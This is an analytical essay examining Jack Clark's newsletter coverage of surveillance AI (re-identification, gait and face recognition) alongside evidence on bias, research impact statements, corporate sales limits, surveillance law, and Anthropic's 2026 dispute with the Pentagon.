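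Some of this technology seems to have come from a team that Clark had covered. Queen Mary University of London announced that in 2022 Veritone bought re-ID technology from Vision Semantics, the startup in issue 109, and used it in a product called Tracker. Track appears to be the same product under another name, although there is no evidence that it uses the method from the 2018 paper. The university described re-ID as "privacy preserving" because it does not use faces. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told MIT Technology Review that following someone who wears the same coat, boots and backpack every day is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

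The 400 customers are good evidence that re-ID is used outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of mass surveillance, because the count doesn't distinguish police forces from other customers or measure how often they used the tool. The public sector accounted for only 6% of Veritone's business, though the company called it its fastest-growing market. Veritone described Track as a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video.

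### Price, demand and law

Price may matter less than Clark's argument implies. A government that fears protest might buy surveillance at almost any price, and one that faces strict courts might refuse it even if it were free. The trade data support the first point, since purchases rose with unrest in autocracies and weak democracies but not in mature democracies.

Track suggests that law matters too. Steelberg said the idea came from asking how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". According to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025), at least a dozen American states limit face recognition, and some police turned to Track for that reason, though MIT Technology Review found it unclear whether police had adopted the tool in places that ban face recognition. Either way, legal limits influenced what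 Veritone built and moved demand towards a different method instead of removing it.

Price may no longer be the obstacle for some buyers. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee's police were considering trading 2.5 million jail booking photos to software companies for face-search licences worth $24,000, or about a cent a photo. A big-city police department can afford $24,000, so the harder question for Milwaukee was whether to allow the exchange.

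None of this refutes Clark, because a lower price and a stronger motive can work together. The trade study cannot separate the two because its analysis of unrest adjusts for each calendar year, which removes anything that changed for every country at once, including any worldwide fall in the price of surveillance. The results therefore indicate who buys more at the going price when unrest rises. To measure the effect of price, researchers would need to know what buyers paid for comparable systems over several years, in places where laws and politics stayed much the same.

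## What did Clark ask of researchers, companies and governments?

If published research makes surveillance cheaper, the people who write the research and sell the technology have some influence over how far surveillance spreads. In the issues discussed here, Clark asked researchers to write about the technology's effects on society in the same papers that presented it, but he did not ask them to stop working on surveillance.

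### Discussing misuse in the paper

In issue 98 (June 2018), Clark accepted that the violence-spotting drone could have humanitarian uses, but pointed out that others could use it to repress people. He wanted researchers to discuss the many possible uses of their work, including harmful ones, in the paper itself, without waiting for public criticism.

He repeated the request in spring 2019 about a dataset for tracking vehicles across a city. *CityFlow* (Tang, Naphade and colleagues, 2019) presents 3.25 hours of video from 40 cameras at 10 intersections in a mid-sized American city, with labels for 666 vehicles, each filmed by at least two of the cameras. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and two American universities, wanted to help cities manage traffic. In *Import AI 140*, Clark agreed that the work would make transport safer and more efficient, but he expected police and intelligence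 services to use it too, and wished the paper had discussed that.

Clark described the dataset as covering pedestrians as well, although Tang and colleagues labelled only vehicles. To protect privacy, they removed faces and number plates from the footage and argued that vehicle re-identification should not use plates at all. These measures protect the drivers in the dataset but do much less for drivers whom a finished system might follow, since software that recognises a car by its shape and colour also works where a camera can't read the plate.

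Under the heading "No Privacy Issues", Zhang and colleagues wrote that VersatileGait, their dataset of simulated walkers, "has no risks for use" because a computer had generated everything in it. Clark quoted this in issue 252 (2021) without disputing it directly, then told readers that gait recognition deserved far more attention. The claim considers only the simulated people in the dataset, whose purpose is to help software recognise real people. In the main comparisons, pretraining on the simulated walkers raised accuracy on real recordings by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

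In issue 273 (November 2021), Clark found a partial exception in the benchmark of damaged re-ID images. Chen and colleagues warned that many people in re-ID footage never knew a camera was recording them, and that the datasets do not reflect the general population. They left out DukeMTMC, a Duke University dataset that its creators had withdrawn over breaches of data collection rules, and urged other researchers to stop using it. Clark liked that they named specific problems, but noted they offered no structural critique of surveillance. He did not mention their call for strict laws on re-ID.

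Clark wrote in the same item that silence about the effects of surveillance was especially typical of papers from Chinese institutions. The examples here don't fit this claim well, since the drone's designers worked in Britain and India, CityFlow came from the United States, and the exception came from China. But there are too few examples to confirm or refute it.

### Do impact statements change the research?

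In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried something close to what Clark wanted by requiring a statement of broader impact in every paper. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 statements. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by calling the requirement "not applicable". Authors used more words associated with benefits than with harms.

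Statements in computer vision, the field behind most surveillance research, averaged 166 words. Those in language processing averaged 340, or 223 without one statement of more than 4,000 words. Ashurst and colleagues did find authors who used the requirement to think carefully about their work. After a year, the organisers replaced it with a checklist, which still asked whether authors had discussed possible harms. Chen and colleagues published their benchmark at NeurIPS that year, so that question may have influenced the passage Clark praised.

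Word counts cannot show whether anyone did different research as a result. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. It studied papers that reviewers at another large conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns. It found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and later reappeared elsewhere, and compared the versions.

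| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Authors made substantive changes to only 17% of the papers, such as removing identifying details or restricting access to data. The team read 25 review histories in full and often found that authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and some ethics review to happen before researchers collect data.

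The study covers all ethical concerns, not just surveillance, and it misses projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging. But a flag from a reviewer who can influence a paper's acceptance puts more pressure on researchers than a comment in a newsletter does, and even those flags usually left the research unchanged.

Clark's expectation that the work would spread beyond research papers is better supported. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri and Agnew, 2023) analysed more than 40,000 computer vision papers and related patents. It linked vision research to more than 11,000 surveillance patents, and found that papers and patents often used language that obscured the surveillance. A patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product, but the connection is common enough that researchers could reasonably discuss it in their papers. A plain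 statement would at least help outsiders see what a method is for.

Researchers can also take practical steps against misuse. In issue 271 (October 2021), Clark gave NVIDIA credit for admitting that its new image generator could help people spread disinformation. The company had also prepared a set of generated images so forensic researchers could test their detectors before the release.

### The sales limits of June 2020

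Companies can refuse customers, which researchers cannot do once they have published a paper. Three companies did so within days of one another in June 2020. As Clark reported in issue 201, IBM said it no longer sold "general purpose" face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition service. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

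Clark attributed this to the political moment after the police killing of George Floyd and to several years of research on bias. The most influential study was *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through commercial software that guesses a person's gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

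Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, so these figures are not false match rates. Clark's summary blurred the distinction by describing the products as facial recognition systems. NIST provided much of the missing evidence on face matching in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred actual face recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups.

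Clark asked which companies would fill the gap that the three had left, and IBM itself turned out to be one. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a national biometrics database three years after its announcement. The contract was worth £54.7 million and covered immigration, passports and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. An IBM spokesperson called the work "consistent with our 2020 commitment", according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's 70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). That claim depends on the words "general purpose" in the commitment, since a system built for one government department arguably has a specific purpose.

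Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024, FedScoop found a Justice Department inventory that listed an FBI project using Rekognition. The entry did not mention face recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI could use that feature. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, saying it had applied to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of Amazon's terms and found that wording only from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the original announcement.

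Microsoft's limit held up best. The company later made new customers apply for access to its face recognition services, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Its April 2025 code of conduct still barred American state and local police from using its AI services for face recognition, though that ban does not mention federal agencies. The code also barred police anywhere from using the services for live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings.

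In 2018, Google promised not to pursue surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. A company can easily announce a voluntary limit and later decide what it meant.

### YOLO after its creator left

In the same June 2020 issue, Clark wrote about Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast and free system for detecting people, cars and other objects in images. Redmon developed three versions, then gave up computer vision research because he was worried about its military uses and its effect on privacy. Clark dated the decision to 2019, though Redmon announced it publicly in February 2020.

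Within months another developer had released YOLOv4, and then someone else YOLOv5. Clark concluded that YOLO's original creator could no longer control it. YOLO was also a standard part of surveillance research by then. Tang and colleagues had used Redmon's YOLOv3 as one of the detectors in their CityFlow tests, and the team from Peking University and Tencent had used it to find the person their robot would follow.

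Redmon's departure did not noticeably slow the field, but restraint could have little effect in his case because anyone could copy YOLO's code. He could withdraw only his own future work. A company that runs face recognition on its own servers, however, can cut off a customer, who then has to find another supplier. This may delay the customer or raise its costs, even if it rarely prevents the purchase.

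YOLO's later history also shows why researchers find it hard to give up omni-use work. In issue 252, Clark covered a team in Argentina that used YOLOv4 to tell dangerous scorpions from harmless ones. If researchers had stopped improving YOLO, it would have been less useful to that team too.

### Why bias is an incomplete objection

*Gender Shades* gave the companies a reason to act, but they could remove that reason by improving their products. IBM updated its software after the study to reduce the differences in error rates. Better training data would eventually resolve the objections to face recognition if unequal error rates were the only problem.

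In issue 271, Clark covered *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), in which Dooley, Downing and colleagues asked 545 Americans with no special training to pick a person out of nine photographs, all showing people of the same gender and skin type. They chose correctly in 55.5% of questions about darker-skinned women and 78.3% of those about lighter-skinned men. Models that the researchers trained themselves scored 89.9% and 94.7% on the same groups.

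Amazon's and Megvii's commercial services scored above 97.3%, leaving too few mistakes to test for bias. The team had also discarded blurred, badly lit and partly hidden faces, so the photographs were easier than a poor frame from a shop camera.

In his comment on the study, Clark discussed what form of bias people would want computers to have, and assumed the answer was none. But in the item above it, he had called re-ID scary because it makes surveillance cheap, and said the technology "just keeps getting better and better". There he was worried about systems that work. A perfectly accurate and unbiased system could identify everyone at a demonstration, and some people would stay at home if they knew that. Removing bias would not reduce this risk, though it would spread it more evenly.

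Mistakes still do serious harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shop theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a poor surveillance image. They held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on video, so the human check added almost nothing. The sales limits that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced five months later would not have prevented the arrest, because the software included components from NEC and Rank One Computing.

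By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition matches. Others may never have become public. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

Police argue that the technology produces leads they would otherwise lack. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the previous year, which returned possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. Amazon made a similar case for some users when its moratorium exempted groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims.

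These numbers can't establish how often the technology is wrong. O'Neill counted arrests, not convictions, and did not estimate how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway. The *Post*'s count can't be compared with a total number of searches. Both sides have a point, since a match can help solve a serious crime but can also lead police to the wrong person if they treat it as proof. Better software and stricter checks would help prevent wrongful arrests, but neither would keep an innocent protester anonymous.

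### A proposal to monitor AI

Lawmakers must decide whether the police should be able to identify people in a crowd, but Clark thought governments knew too little about AI to write good laws. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021) proposed that governments track AI continuously. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark was at Anthropic.

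They wanted governments to test products already on sale and to track research progress through papers, benchmarks and spending. A government could then check whether a product obeyed the law, publish rankings of the fairest systems, or get early warning of a new capability. Their examples of recent policy failures included the rapid spread of face recognition through private companies such as Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet.

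In their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark listed pedestrian re-ID and speaker recognition among the capabilities to watch, and said governments should know when AI sharply cuts the cost of surveillance. They also suggested comparing standard benchmark scores with scores on deliberately difficult images. The re-ID results on damaged images support that advice.

But they discussed re-ID under national security, and said that analysing data on such capabilities might give a government "a strategic edge". Governments are also the main customers for mass surveillance, and one that wants to watch its citizens could use the same data to find out which laboratory has the best tracker and when the price has fallen. Better information would help the public most where courts, legislators and journalists can see it too.

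### What the law now covers

The European Union's AI Act goes further than monitoring. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage. Police can still search recorded video under looser rules.

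The Act's definition of biometric identification covers features such as gait and body shape as well as faces. It does not list clothing as an example, so a re-ID system that relies mostly on coats and bags may be harder to classify. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so most of the systems in the papers Clark criticised would fall outside it until somebody turned them into products.

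American law on face recognition varies by city and state. When Microsoft revised its code in April 2025, Congress had still not passed the federal law the company was waiting for. San Francisco banned its own city departments from using face recognition in 2019. Illinois requires private companies to obtain consent before they collect face scans, but exempts state and local government. Rules about faces also leave room for products such as Veritone's Track, which follows people by their bodies and clothes.

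### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use the Claude models made by Clark's company, Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop them.

Amodei's reasoning resembled Clark's argument about cost. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, he wrote, but powerful AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On this view, a promise to obey the law is not enough, because legislators wrote the law when nobody could afford to combine so much data.

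The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Clark had asked in 2020 who steps in when a company holds back. In this case it was OpenAI, his former employer, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's response. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

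Anthropic's refusal had a commercial cost, unlike a paragraph on broader impacts. It was also narrower than the concerns in Clark's newsletter. Clark had worried about surveillance everywhere, but Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the exception protected only Americans. Clark is not a neutral judge of the episode, because as a co-founder he has a financial interest in Anthropic and in its reputation for restraint.
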